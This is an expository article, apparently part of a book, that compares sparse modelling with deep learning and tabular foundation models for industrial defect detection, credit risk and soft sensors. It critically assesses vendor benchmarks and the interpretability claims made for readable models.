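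In *Sparse Statistical Modeling in Condensed Matter Physics*, McGee and Dordevic (2026) sorted the first 100 elements into four classes according to whether and when they conduct electricity without resistance. A sparse classifier given 27 candidate properties classified 82 elements correctly, compared with 45 for always naming the largest class. The results cover all 100 elements, and McGee and Dordevic don't describe holding any back as a test, so the results are weaker evidence than a test on held-out elements would be.

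They also reanalysed 206 entries on heavy fermions, metals whose electrons behave as if unusually massive, and compared the results with their own earlier deep-learning study. The sparse classifier scored 0.92 at identifying superconductors among these metals, compared with 0.86 for deep learning, but 0.79 compared with 0.88 for antiferromagnets. For the electrons' effective mass, a sparse regression on the chemical composition explained about 30% of the variation. After they applied singular value decomposition, which replaces the original features with weighted mixtures of them, this rose to 86%, compared with 78% for deep learning.

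McGee and Dordevic acknowledge that the mixtures make the model harder to interpret, so the model that beat deep learning was not the readable one. The size of the improvement is also puzzling, because re-mixing the same features can't improve the best fit that a weighted sum achieves on its training data. Re-mixing can help on new samples by discarding unstable mixtures, but confirming that requires testing on them.

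Eurika Kaiser, Nathan Kutz and Steven Brunton (2018), in *Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics for model predictive control in the low-data limit*, used SINDy to learn how a system responds to a controller. The controller uses the learned model to simulate the next few moments, picks the best sequence of actions, carries out the first one and then plans again. In simulated systems that included competing animal populations, a fighter aircraft and the chaotic Lorenz equations, SINDy needed much less data than a neural network, was less affected by noise and ran faster. When there were extremely few measurements, a purely linear model was a useful stopgap until there was enough data for SINDy.

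SINDy's inventors ran this test on simulated systems that suited the method. The Lorenz equations describe three changing quantities. A library of all polynomial terms up to the second degree gives 30 possible weights, of which only seven should be non-zero. A network trained from scratch had to approximate functions that SINDy could represent exactly. The result shows how much less data a sparse model can need when the system has a short equation, but a real machine with friction, delays and worn parts may not have one.

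### Models that have already seen millions of tables

The neural networks in these studies knew nothing before they saw the training data. Tabular foundation models do not start from nothing. The best-known family is TabPFN, made by the company Prior Labs, whose latest version appeared in May 2026. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), the company's technical report, describes how it works:

1. Prior Labs generates artificial tables from random networks of causes and effects, and trains a neural network to predict missing labels in them. The network sees no real tables at this stage.
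2. The user gives the trained network a table of labelled rows together with the rows to predict. The network's weights no longer change, and there is nothing to tune.
3. The network summarises the values in each column, then condenses each row into a list of 512 numbers.
4. In 24 successive blocks, the labelled rows exchange information with each other, and each new row draws information from the labelled ones.
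5. For a classification task, the network compares the final numbers for the new row with those for every labelled row, and gives similar rows a high weight. The weights add up to 1, and the predicted chance of a class is the total weight of the rows that belong to it.

If the 70 training wafers included seven defective ones and the network gave those seven a combined weight of 0.3, it would predict a 30% chance of a defect. TabPFN-3 averages several such predictions, each from a differently transformed version of the table. An engineer could list the wafers with the highest weights but couldn't follow how the network calculated their similarity to the new wafer.

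Like the lasso, TabPFN can learn from few rows because it relies on assumptions about the data. The lasso's one assumption is that most weights are zero, which the engineers can state and question. TabPFN's assumptions are whatever regularities are shared by the artificial tables it was trained on, and nobody can write them out in full.

Its main public test is TabArena, a collection of 51 data sets. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers support state-of-the-art claims, lists 30 tasks with two classes, 8 with more than two and 13 with numerical outcomes. TabArena repeatedly splits each data set into training and test parts and ranks methods by Elo, a rating system from chess. An untuned random forest has a rating of 1,000, and a 400-point lead means an expected win on 91% of data sets.

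In Prior Labs' table from May 2026, TabPFN-3 has a rating of 1,677 without any tuning. CatBoost has 1,420 with tuning and several versions combined, so TabPFN-3 would beat it on about four data sets in five. A paid version of TabPFN-3 that uses more computing time on each table reaches 1,800. Prior Labs tested its own model, and Nick Erickson, who led the creation of TabArena, contributed to the report. Rival laboratories have since reported higher ratings for their own pretrained models. By November 2026, two of these, LimiX-2-1016 and Kumo-Tabular, held the top two places for classification, according to *Seldon TFM family* (2026).

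Linear models do badly on this benchmark. Prior Labs leaves them out of its main table, but *TabArena* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, rates them between 856 and 919 in one table, below the untuned random forest. On average, the best method for each data set had an error 31% lower than that of the best linear version and 8% lower than that of tuned and combined CatBoost. If error means the distance from a perfect AUC, the best method would typically have an AUC of about 86% where the best linear version had 80%.

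Linear models sometimes win. In a table from *TabAbax* (2026), a report on another foundation model, the best linear model won 29% of its pairwise comparisons, while CatBoost won 56%. The 2025 benchmark shows that plain linear models are usually less accurate on these data, but it did not include rule lists or points tables, so it does not show how well a carefully built readable model would do.

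The wafer plant's table, with more features than samples, more closely resembles the data in another of Prior Labs' tests. That test used six data sets, mostly biomedical, with 102 to 322 samples and 1,117 to 22,215 features. TabPFN-3 had the best average score when Prior Labs combined 32 of its predictions, each of which uses at most 200 features by default. The lasso is well suited to gene-expression tables of this shape, but Prior Labs names boosted trees and another foundation model as its primary comparisons, so the test doesn't show which approach would suit the plant better.

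### Credit risk, an independent comparison

Credit risk prediction has long relied on readable models. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), an independent study by university researchers, compared 33 methods for predicting which borrowers would default, using 14 loan data sets. The researchers tuned the conventional methods but used the foundation models as supplied. TabPFN-3 had a higher AUC than CatBoost on 13 of the 14 data sets and than logistic regression on all 14.

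They then shrank nine of the larger data sets step by step to imitate small ones, and removed defaults from six data sets to imitate rare events. The table gives average AUCs. Its rows cover different data sets, so only figures in the same row are directly comparable.

| Test | Data sets | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full data | 14 | 76.4% | 75.0% | 71.5% |
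| 750 loans in each set | 9 | 70.0% | 67.7% | 67.3% |
| 15% of loans default | 6 | 78.3% | 77.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.25% of loans default | 6 | 71.8% | 68.3% | 68.9% |

TabPFN-3's lead over logistic regression was smallest in the two conditions for which vendors recommend sparse modelling. It fell from 6.7 points to 2.9 as defaults became rare, and was 2.7 points with 750 loans. This fits the argument from noise, since complicated patterns are hard to detect in such data. But TabPFN-3 was still ahead in both conditions, and scarcity hurt boosted trees more than logistic regression.

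The gap was wider for a related task, predicting what share of a loan the bank would lose after a default. With only 130 loans, TabPFN-3 explained 45% of the variation in losses on average, CatBoost 33% and linear regression 17%. On the full data sets, TabPFN-3's relative gains over CatBoost also tended to be larger when there were fewer rows. For predicting defaults, its AUC was 4.4% higher on a set of 1,225 loans and only 0.2% higher on one of 80,000, but the largest gain, 5.9%, was on a set of 100,000.

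Many of the differences are small. Baesens and colleagues treated two methods as equivalent if their AUCs differed by less than one percentage point. By that standard, they estimated a 57% probability that TabPFN-3 is better than CatBoost and an 87% probability that it is better than logistic regression.

A defender of readable models could also object to the design of the comparison. Rudin's claim concerns data that analysts have prepared carefully. Credit analysts typically divide features such as age and income into bands before they fit a scorecard, which lets it fit curved relationships. Here, logistic regression received standardised numbers. For tables with more than 99 features, Baesens and colleagues replaced the features with at most 99 combinations of them, so no method could benefit from selecting a few original columns. They included no rule learners or sparse trees. These choices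 probably hurt the results of readable models, although it's hard to say whether they account for five points.

Logistic regression was clearly better at predicting the overall default rate. TabPFN-3 ranked borrowers well but underestimated the default rate on every data set, by 1.4 percentage points on average, while logistic regression's average error was below 0.1 points. With the same bias, a factory that inspected every pump with a predicted risk above 25% would miss some pumps whose true risk was above that level. Engineers can correct the bias with a separate set of labelled samples, but a plant with only ten known defects can't set any aside.

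### Smaller versions for ordinary processors

Vendors of sparse modelling stress that their models run on a factory's own machines. Foundation models are harder to run there because they usually need a graphics processor. Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this disadvantage in *Pocket Foundation Models* by training boosted trees to reproduce a foundation model's probabilities. The factory then runs only the trees.

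A foundation model that has already been given a row and its label more or less copies the label, so its probabilities are no more useful for teaching than the label itself. Tanna and colleagues therefore divided the training data into five parts and had the model label each part using only the other four.

On 153 data sets, the foundation model TabICLv2 had an average AUC of 90.8% and took 151 milliseconds per batch on a GPU. Boosted trees trained to imitate it had an average AUC of 88.2% and took 1.9 milliseconds on one CPU core. CatBoost, trained on the original labels, had 87.6% and took 1.2 milliseconds. The imitating trees lost most of TabICLv2's advantage over CatBoost and beat CatBoost on only 51% of the data sets. Nearly all their gain came from tables with 21 features or fewer. On a table of internet advertisements with 1,558 features, they had an AUC of 95.0%, compared with 97.8%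 for CatBoost.

The comparison may also favour the new method. The abstract calls the CatBoost baseline tuned, but the experiment's description says there was no tuning for individual tasks, and each figure comes from a single run. The resulting models are small enough for a factory computer but no easier to interpret. Each has up to 300 trees with up to 64 end points per tree, or at most about 19,000 end points in total.

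In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (October 2026), Cannistraci and Vogt shrank the foundation models themselves. They replaced several consecutive blocks of a model with a single linear formula, which they fitted with ridge regression to approximate the blocks' output from their input. This requires no labels or retraining.

In tests of eight models on 171 data sets, removing half the blocks lowered the median AUC by at most 0.2 percentage points for any model. In TabPFN-3, 23 of the 24 blocks could be removed. On hospital records from a public database, this lowered the AUC by 0.9 points, made predictions 2.4 times as fast and cut memory use to a sixth. The older TabPFNv2 lost ten points on average when only one block remained.

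The removed blocks did necessary work that was close to linear. When Cannistraci and Vogt left them out without putting the formula in their place, most models collapsed, some to the level of guessing. A much simpler model still might not do as well, because part of the work happens elsewhere in the network. TabPFN-3 does its essential processing in the earlier stages that condense columns and rows, and these remained intact. Among the six models with the simpler internal design, the largest average loss was 12.8 points, on monks-2, an artificial puzzle whose labels follow a logical rule. A shallow network of this kind takes less compute to run, but its remaining stages still have far too many weights for an engineer to trace how it reached a prediction.

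### Results from plants and their suppliers

Industrial plants often use soft sensors, models that estimate a slow or costly measurement from readings that arrive continuously. The thermometers on a distillation column might report every minute, while the laboratory analyses the product three times a day. One month then yields more than 40,000 rows of temperatures but only about 90 laboratory results, so the model has to be trained on a small labelled dataset.

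Engineers have published peer-reviewed applications of the lasso to such problems for over a decade. In 2011, for instance, Simone Pampuri and colleagues presented a version that estimates wafer measurements from the readings of the machine that processed them, fitting related groups of production data together. Sparse methods have usually had to replace other linear models rather than deep learning. When Manabu Kano and colleagues surveyed Japanese process companies, most soft sensors used ordinary linear regression or partial least squares, which combines all the readings into a few weighted sums. The companies' main complaint was that accuracy declined as the process changed.

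Partial least squares gives every reading some weight. A lasso would drop some readings, so engineers would have fewer sensors to maintain, but it might not predict better because it would lose the benefit of averaging similar thermometers.

The SIRUS results on the public SECOM data remain among the most useful for semiconductor yield, because they come from a real production line and specify which methods were compared. The random forest's AUC was only one point higher than that of SIRUS's six rules. The data contain so few failures that each AUC has a standard error of about three points, so the test can't show that the forest is better. This result supports Rudin's claim in a case where every method does only moderately well.

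Toshiba's work is harder to judge because the tests described earlier of HMLasso and Transfer Lasso, which the Toshiba researcher Masaaki Takada co-designed, did not use factory data. The tests show that the methods can work under the conditions they were designed for, but not how much scrap or inspection time they have saved at a Toshiba plant.

Fujitsu announced its Wide Learning method in 2018. The method searches through combinations of conditions, keeps those strongly associated with an outcome, and weights them to make a prediction, so users can read the combinations behind a result. Fujitsu claimed that Wide Learning found more of the rare cases in public marketing and medical data than deep learning did. Deep learning was a weak baseline, however, since boosted trees were generally better on tables at the time. No independent test of Wide Learning on factory data appears to have been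 published.

NEC's researchers have published more about their method, which the company markets as heterogeneous mixture learning. The peer-reviewed 2014 paper *Fully-Automatic Bayesian Piecewise Sparse Linear Models*, by Riki Eto, Ryohei Fujimaki and colleagues, describes a decision tree in which each branch ends in a small regression instead of a fixed prediction. For example, the tree might use a formula based on pressure and gas flow for wafers from a hot chamber, and one based on humidity for all others. The method chooses the branches and the features in each formula together, and penalises both, so users don't have to choose the number of formulas in advance.

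This suits processes that behave differently under different conditions, and each formula remains readable. But when there are few samples, dividing them leaves little data for fitting each formula. If the plant's 70 training wafers fell evenly into three branches, each formula would be fitted to about 23 wafers, with two or three defects among them. NEC has promoted the method for forecasting demand for electricity and goods, where records are plentiful. As with Wide Learning, there appears to be no published factory trial by anyone outside the company.

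All these plant results except Toshiba's Transfer Lasso date from 2019 or earlier, and the first TabPFN appeared in 2022. Engineers can compare their own sparse model with TabPFN-3 by running both on the same training and test wafers, since TabPFN-3 needs no tuning and Prior Labs permits internal evaluation. If the two are about equally accurate, the plant loses little accuracy by using the sparse model, which its engineers can read. If TabPFN-3 is clearly better across many repeated splits, the sparse model is probably missing something, such as a fault that occurs only when two readings are high together. The engineers could then add that combination as a feature and fit the lasso again.

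## Finding defects in images with sparse coding

Many factories inspect their products with cameras. The same scratch could appear anywhere on a part, so no single pixel in a photograph has a fixed meaning, and a short list of important pixels would be useless to an inspector. Sparse coding instead learns small patterns from pictures of good products, uses them as features, and flags image patches that it can't rebuild from them.

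### Rebuilding an image from learned patterns

Carrera, Manganini and colleagues (2017), in *Defect Detection in SEM Images of Nanofibrous Materials*, describe a complete version of the method. They inspected sheets of tangled polymer fibres, a material with uses in filters and medicine, under a scanning electron microscope. Their software works as follows:

1. Cut images of good material into overlapping patches of 15 by 15 pixels, so that each patch is a list of 225 brightness values. Discard patches that are too dark to contain much fibre, and subtract the average brightness from each of the others so that only its pattern matters.
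2. Learn a dictionary of patterns from some of these patches.
3. Rebuild the other good patches, using only a few patterns for each, and record how well this works.
4. Do the same for every patch in a new image.
5. Flag any patch whose result would be rare in good material. Each pixel lies in many overlapping patches, so decide by majority vote whether it belongs to a defect.

Steps 2 and 3 need different patches because a dictionary rebuilds the patches it learned from unusually well. To learn the dictionary, the software looks for the patterns and weights that minimise

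Σ ( ½ ‖x − Σ cₖdₖ‖² + λ Σ |cₖ| )

Here the outer sum runs over the patches, x is a patch, dₖ is a pattern of the same size, and cₖ is the weight of that pattern in that patch. The double bars with the small 2 mean the sum of squared errors over the pixels. For a single patch this is the lasso, with pixels in place of samples and patterns in place of features. The patterns are unknown too, so the algorithm alternates between finding the weights for the current patterns and adjusting the patterns to suit those weights. The squared values in each pattern must add up to 1. Otherwise the algorithm could reduce the penalty without changing the rebuilt image, by doubling every pattern and halving every weight.

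A patch of four pixels shows how a defect stands out. The pixels are listed in the order top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right, and the dictionary contains a vertical edge (½, −½, ½, −½) and a horizontal edge (½, ½, −½, −½). A good patch of (10, −10, 10, −10) is 20 times the vertical edge. With λ at 1, soft thresholding reduces that weight to 19, which leaves an error with a length (the square root of the sum of squares) of 1. A diagonal scratch might give (10, −10, −10, 10). Neither edge resembles it, so both weights are zero and the error has a length of 20.

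Carrera and colleagues record the sum of the absolute weights as well as the reconstruction error. The software can rebuild some defects accurately, but only with an unusually large or complicated mixture of patterns. It flags a patch if good material rarely produces that combination of error and weights.

### What a heat map explains

The software can colour each part of an image by its error, producing a heat map in which suspicious areas look bright. Unlike a post-hoc explanation of a black-box model, this map shows the numbers the software uses to make its decision. An inspector can also compare the original patch with the rebuilt one to see what is missing.

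The map shows where the problem is, but not what caused it. In the fibre sheets, small drops from the spinning machine leave beads, larger drops spread into thin films, and dust sometimes gets trapped. All three can look bright on the map, but an engineer would adjust the machine for the drops and look elsewhere for the source of the dust. The weights don't help much, because they describe a mixture of small edges and stripes. The "causes" that Someda says sparse modelling extracts are here just the patterns that make up the patch, not physical faults such as a leaking nozzle.

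Sparse coding can also miss a defect that is much larger than the patches. In an example from *MLF-SC* (Imamura, Azuma and colleagues, 2021), defect-free images had errors between 15 and 30. An image with a small defect had an error of 34, so the software could detect it, but an image with a large defect had an error of only 16, because only the edges of the defect looked unusual at the scale of a patch. Bigger patches would help, but Carrera and colleagues avoided them because they would need much more training data and computing time.

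### The solar-cell benchmark

HACARUS's best-known evidence for its SPECTRO software is a comparison on images of solar cells. In his 2019 slides, Someda reports 90% accuracy for SPECTRO after training on 60 images. He reports 85% for a support vector machine (SVM), which separates good and defective cells using hand-designed image features, and 86% for a deep neural network, each trained on 800 images.

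The original study, *Automatic Classification of Defective Photovoltaic Module Cells in Electroluminescence Images* (Deitsch, Christlein and colleagues, 2018), comes from researchers in Erlangen and Nuremberg. Someda's 2020 article attributes it to Cornell University, perhaps because Cornell runs the website where they posted their preprint. The researchers passed a current through solar panels to make them glow, so that disconnected parts appeared dark. They cut the pictures into 2,624 images of single cells and asked an expert to label them, counting as defects only faults known to reduce power by more than 3%.

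Some of the cells were monocrystalline, meaning each is made of a single silicon crystal, and the others were polycrystalline. The table shows the results for each type.

| Cell type | Method | AUC | Good cells passed | Defective cells caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monocrystalline | SVM | 94.0% | 83.8% | 87.3% |
| Monocrystalline | Neural network | 95.2% | 90.3% | 82.8% |
| Polycrystalline | SVM | 83.2% | 72.8% | 72.8% |
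| Polycrystalline | Neural network | 93.8% | 86.1% | 86.0% |

HACARUS reports results only for the monocrystalline cells, on which the two original methods performed almost equally well. It omits the polycrystalline cells, which make up 59% of the data and on which the neural network had its clearest advantage. These cells consist of many fused pieces of silicon. Song, Odongo and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Case Study on the Performance of Machine Learning Methods* that the natural texture of the pieces is easy to confuse with damage. A dictionary would have to represent all that texture without learning to rebuild cracks. The 2019 slides state that the comparison covers monocrystalline modules, but the text of the 2020 article doesn't.

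The figure of 800 is also misleading. Deitsch and colleagues trained their models on 1,968 cells, of which 815 were monocrystalline, and each model had to handle both types. SPECTRO seems to have had to handle only one, which is easier. The comparison doesn't show that the other methods needed 800 images, because HACARUS did not report retraining them on 60. The smallest training set Deitsch and colleagues tried had about 490 cells. Performance improved roughly with the logarithm of the number of images, so each doubling brought a similar gain.

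The accuracies may not measure the same thing either. HACARUS's figures of 85% and 86% are close to 85.6% and 86.6%, the averages of the last two columns for the monocrystalline cells. It is unclear from the slides whether SPECTRO's 90% is also an average, or how many cells it is based on. If HACARUS used the same 259 monocrystalline test cells, the 90% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so chance could account for much of SPECTRO's lead.

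SPECTRO might also have targeted a different kind of fault. Deitsch and colleagues mention an earlier method that learned basic patterns from 300 images of defect-free cells and reached 93.4% accuracy. It treated breaks in a cell's fine contact lines the same as cracks, although these breaks usually reduce power only slightly. Any detector that learns only from flawless cells has this difficulty, because it can detect anomalies but can't tell which ones matter.

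HACARUS's most striking figures concern speed:

| | SVM | Neural network | SPECTRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 19 seconds |
| Prediction | 8 minutes | 20 seconds | 10 seconds |

The times for the first two methods come from the full mixed data set, with 1,968 training cells and 656 test cells. The SVM took about 0.9 seconds per training image and SPECTRO about 0.3, so the 90-fold difference in total training time is only threefold per image. The network took 0.03 seconds per cell to make predictions on a graphics processor. SPECTRO would have taken 0.04 seconds per cell if its ten-second prediction time covered the 259 monocrystalline test cells, but the slides specify neither the number of images nor the hardware. Deitsch and colleagues found that simpler image features cut the slowest step of the SVM's prediction from about eight minutes to between 12 and 23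 seconds, with similar performance.

As vendors say, training a deep network from labelled images usually takes a graphics processor. Deitsch and colleagues considered it impractical to train theirs on an ordinary processor. Running the trained network takes much less computing power, and an ordinary desktop processor took about 1.1 seconds per cell. A typical production line makes about 90,000 cells a day, or roughly one a second, so one such processor would fall slightly behind. A graphics processor would finish the day's cells in about 45 minutes. A line with that output also provides plenty of images, although someone still has to label them.

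### Ten thousand ceiling tiles

Someda's 2020 article also describes a manufacturer whose inspection system kept missing a particular defect in gypsum ceiling tiles. HACARUS trained SPECTRO on 200 images of good tiles and applied it to 10,000 products, with a reported accuracy of 99%.

An accuracy of 99% means that the software was wrong about 100 of the 10,000 tiles. If 100 tiles were defective, a system that passed every tile would score the same. If only ten were defective, the software might have caught all ten and raised 100 false alarms, or missed all ten and raised 90. The article doesn't give the number of defective tiles, so readers can't tell which case is closest. The manufacturer would need to know how many defective tiles SPECTRO caught and how many good ones it rejected.

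Training took about two minutes and each prediction about 0.3 seconds on the company's own processors, so SPECTRO could check all 10,000 tiles in 50 minutes without a graphics processor. The training set of 200 images was larger than the 20 or 50 that HACARUS mentions elsewhere. At 1,600 by 1,200 pixels each, the images could also supply 1.5 million separate patches of 16 by 16 pixels, but these patches show only how the surface varies within and between 200 tiles. If all of those tiles came from one batch of gypsum, the extra patches would not prepare the software for a slightly darker batch.

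### Tests by independent researchers

Carrera and colleagues published their fibre images, so other researchers could try different methods on the same data. The set contains five images of good material and 40 with defects. Carrera and colleagues learned the dictionary and the normal range of errors from only the good images, but they used five defective ones to choose settings such as λ. They tested the method on the remaining 35.

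The software had an AUC of 92.6%, calculated over individual pixels, compared with 81.2% for another sparse-coding method with the same dictionary and 79.6% for a method based on contrast and edge strength. Carrera and colleagues point out that large defects dominate this measure, so they also checked how much of each defect the software covered. At a setting that wrongly flagged about 5% of good pixels, it covered more than 60% of the area of at least half the defects.

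That setting would still be inconvenient for an inspector, because the falsely flagged area is almost four times the size of the defects. Defects cover 1.3% of an average image, or about 9,000 of its 713,000 pixels, while the 5% of good pixels that are falsely flagged come to about 35,000. Most of the false alarms occurred where fibres crossed or ran very close together.

A year later, *Anomaly Detection in Nanofibrous Materials by CNN-Based Self-Similarity* (Napoletano, Piccoli and Schettini, 2018) tested a pretrained neural network on the same 35 images. The network had learned to recognise scenes and objects from 1.2 million photographs that were not chosen to show fibres. Napoletano and colleagues used it without further training to convert each patch into a list of numbers. They grouped the lists from four good images and kept one typical patch from each group, then measured how far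 each new patch was from the most similar patches in this collection. They used the fifth good image to set the alarm threshold.

Napoletano and colleagues achieved an AUC of about 97%. At the same rate of false alarms as before, their method covered more than 85% of the area of at least half the defects. It needed no defective images for training or tuning, and its best version kept only ten typical patches. However, they compared several patch sizes on the images they used for testing, which may have inflated the result. Patches of 32 by 32 pixels gave about 97% on average, but the worst sizes gave only about 90%, lower than sparse coding achieved. They also acknowledged that detecting small defects needed more work.

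The two methods took similar amounts of time. Sparse coding needed about 53 seconds per image on an ordinary processor, and Carrera and colleagues say that skipping every second patch makes it four times as fast with little loss of detail. The faster version of the neural method took 15 seconds on a computer with a graphics processor. Either would be fast enough here because preparing the next sample takes longer. *A Defect Detection Method for Functional Membranes in Flexible Sensors*, a later study, still describes automated detection of these microscopic defects as relatively underexplored.

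The ranking reversed on MVTec AD, a public benchmark of real products with five kinds of texture and ten kinds of object. Imamura and colleagues applied ordinary sparse coding to the textures. On average, it passed 76% of good images and caught 81% of defective ones. Napoletano and colleagues' method passed 77% and caught only 54%, and networks trained from scratch also did worse overall than sparse coding. The comparison is rough because Imamura and colleagues took the other methods' results from an earlier publication and each method had its own alarm threshold. It still supports the claim that sparse coding can beat deep learning when the network has to learn everything from the factory's own images.

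Imamura and colleagues then combined the two approaches. Their method, MLF-SC, passes an image through VGG16, a pretrained network, and applies sparse coding to the outputs of three of its inner layers instead of to the pixels. Deeper layers summarise larger areas, so the method can detect both a small hole and a large stain. It scores the image by adding up only the five largest errors, so that a small defect isn't obscured by hundreds of normal patches. The last column of the table comes from *Anomaly as Non-Conformity via Training-Free Graph Laplacian Energy Minimization* (2026), which introduces the detector ANoCo. All figures are AUCs for whole images.

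| Texture | Sparse coding on pixels | Sparse coding on VGG16 features | ANoCo, one good image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | 58% | 99% | 99.8% |
| Grid | 89% | 97% | 100% |
| Leather | 95% | 99% | – |
| Tile | 86% | 92% | – |
| Wood | 97% | 99% | – |

Ordinary sparse coding was excellent on wood but little better than guessing on carpet, so a vendor could truthfully present a very good result on one material that would not carry over to another. Sparse coding learned its dictionary for each texture from all of the benchmark's defect-free training images of that texture, while ANoCo used one image and a pretrained network.

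Researchers at the Hokkaido Research Organization, a public body in northern Japan, wanted a detector that could run and retrain on a small, cheap computer inside a machine. Local food factories make many products in small quantities. The project summary *エッジデバイス向け異常検知 AI モデルの開発* explains that their X-ray machines and metal detectors can't find every foreign object, so people still have to look for them. A detection model can become less accurate as the seasons change or its sensor ages. The researchers put the price of one suitable small computer with a powerful graphics processor at more than 300,000 yen.

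Honma and Zen, in *エッジAI向け異常検知モデルに関する研究*, began by comparing two neural networks that compress an image and rebuild it, one of which used a sparse representation in the middle. After training on small numbers of handwritten digits, as few as 50, the sparse network rebuilt digits more accurately. With the same number of images, it took about 16% longer to train on a desktop computer and 8% longer on a Raspberry Pi 4, a computer the size of a bank card. One pass through 50 images took 0.028 seconds on the desktop and 0.37 seconds on the Raspberry Pi, so the 1,000 passes they used would take about 28 seconds and six minutes. These times make retraining inside a machine plausible, but the test involved no defects.

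Their other test used MLF-SC to look for human hairs on minced pork. They trained it on 50 image blocks without hair, taken with a camera that records several wavelengths of light, and chose the three wavelengths that made hair easiest to detect. In their published example, the heat map was bright where the hair lay. Honma and Zen give no count of hairs found, hairs missed or false alarms, so the result demonstrates the method but doesn't measure its accuracy. They also didn't time MLF-SC on the Raspberry Pi. It has to run VGG16 before the sparse coding, so the times for the digit networks don't show whether it would be practical there.

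### Pretrained networks and a few good images

Someda's 2020 article lists large volumes of defective samples among the conditions that deep learning often requires. The solar-cell network needed them because it learned from labelled examples of both good and defective cells. Detectors that use a pretrained network to describe patches and then compare them with good ones, as Napoletano and colleagues did, do not have this requirement.

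PatchCore, which *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2021) introduced, became the standard method of this kind. *IM-IAD* (2023), a benchmark study of industrial inspection methods, sets out its main steps:

1. Pass the good images through a network that has already learned from a large collection of everyday photographs, and save its description of every patch.
2. Reduce this collection by repeatedly keeping the patch that differs most from those already kept, so that a smaller collection still covers the variety of good parts.
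3. Describe the patches of a new image in the same way, and measure how far each is from the most similar one in the collection.
4. Flag the image if at least one patch is too far away, and use the patch scores to draw a heat map.

The weights of PatchCore's network never change, so the factory doesn't have to train it. PatchCore matched earlier methods with only a fraction of the good images. Its heat map, like that of sparse coding, shows the numbers behind the decision. The software could also show an inspector the most similar good patch, but nobody could easily work out why the network produces similar outputs for the two patches.

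More recent detectors use networks such as DINOv2, which learned from a huge number of unlabelled images. *AnomalyDINO* (2024) applied it to patch-based detection with few good images. *SubspaceAD* (Lendering, Akdag and Bondarev, 2026) returned to rebuilding patches. It uses DINOv2 to describe patches from a few good images, then finds a small set of patterns whose weighted sums can rebuild these descriptions. A new patch's anomaly score measures how much of its description the patterns can't rebuild. Sparse coding chooses a few patterns separately for each patch, whereas SubspaceAD uses the same small set for all patches.

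With a single good image of each product, SubspaceAD achieved an average AUC of 97.1% on MVTec AD for deciding whether an image contained a defect, and 97.5% for locating the defective pixels. On VisA, another benchmark of products, it reached 93.2% and 98.2%. *AD-DINOv3* (2025), trained on good and defective images of other products, reached 91.6% for locating defective pixels on MVTec AD without any example images of the products it was tested on. A detector can score well on the pixel measure while missing many small defects, a weakness that Carrera and colleagues described.

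These results remove much of sparse coding's advantage of needing few images, at least for products like those in the benchmarks. But one image of a good part can't show how much good parts vary. A detector that has seen one tile under one lamp might flag every tile after the lighting changes. MVTec AD 2, a harder successor to the first benchmark, includes transparent and overlapping objects and changes in lighting, so a near-perfect score on the original set is weak evidence of good performance under such conditions. Researchers have kept improving this type of detector, with methods such as *DuoAD* (2026) and *One Subspace Is Not Enough* (2026).

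No published study appears to compare SPECTRO with PatchCore or any of its successors. A factory could do so fairly cheaply by training each system on the same 20 images of good parts, then testing each on the same mixture of good and defective parts. The defective parts would be needed only for testing, so a few dozen collected over several months might be enough to reveal a large difference.

### What companies and laboratories are installing

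HACARUS now markets an inspection tool, HACARUS CHECK, that looks for scratches, missing parts and misalignment. It displays boxes and heat maps that show how likely and how severe a defect is. HACARUS describes this display as explainable because it locates the fault exactly, but the product description doesn't mention sparse modelling. The tool may still use sparse coding, but buyers can't infer that from the heat maps, because neural networks can produce them too. Deitsch and colleagues, for example, mapped the image regions that most influenced their network's classification. Some of these maps highlighted the damage in a defective cell even though the network had classified the cell as free of defects.

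Sandia National Laboratories, which develops parts for US nuclear weapons, has chosen patch-based detection to inspect its ceramic components. Buntz (2026), in *Sandia turns to lightweight AI to speed up ceramic inspections*, interviewed the project's leader, Jesse Adamczyk, while his team was introducing the system. Inspectors had been spending up to an hour checking each part under a microscope for cracks, chips and holes, and took one to two years to learn the job. Adamczyk estimated that manual inspection in industry is often about 80% effective, because people get tired and make mistakes.

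The new system combines photographs of the surface with ultrasound images of the interior. Its software checks an image in 50 to 200 milliseconds and flags areas that look unusual. Adamczyk named PatchCore and DINOv2 as examples of available models, and said such models can be as small as about a gigabyte and are quick to install on local computers. Running a detector on site is therefore no longer a special advantage of sparse modelling. Storing and displaying the images was one of the bigger difficulties, so the team built its own web application.

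Sandia aims to detect more than 99% of defects and reduce inspection from an hour to minutes, but Buntz reports no measured detection rate. Testing is hard because some defects occur in at most one part in a thousand, so the team makes its own examples, sometimes by hitting a part with a hammer. This can produce a realistic crack, but not discolouration or foreign material from an earlier stage of production, so the detection rate for those faults may remain uncertain.

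Inspectors see the original image beside the map of suspicious areas, with the most suspicious images first. They can reject a part as soon as they confirm one serious defect, instead of scanning every surface. They can also overrule the software or add a label, which gives the team more data for later models. If an inspector can't tell what a flagged area is, the part goes to manual examination or an engineering review. New inspectors need about a week of training. Adamczyk said that those who tried the system liked it, but it would take controlled experiments to show whether such maps help people make better decisions.

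At Sandia, the inspectors have the final say because the laboratory organised the work that way, and they can use the network without understanding its calculations. Adamczyk expects pressure to remove people from the process eventually, and said that the laboratory could reconsider their role in some years if the results are consistent and no defects get through.

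## What people do with a model they can read

An engineer may want an interpretable model so that she can predict the model's output for a new wafer, follow that output when it is right, notice when it is wrong, or learn something about the process, such as what contaminates the wafers. A short list of sensors and weights clearly helps with the first of these, but whether it helps with the other three is less certain.

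### Weighted sums that nobody can read

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton disputed the popular belief that linear models are always more interpretable than deep networks. He distinguished several meanings of "interpretable", which *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark of readable models, still uses. A model is simulatable if a person can take in all of it and calculate its output. It is decomposable if each feature and weight makes sense separately. Algorithmic transparency concerns the fitting procedure, for instance whether it is guaranteed to find the best weights.

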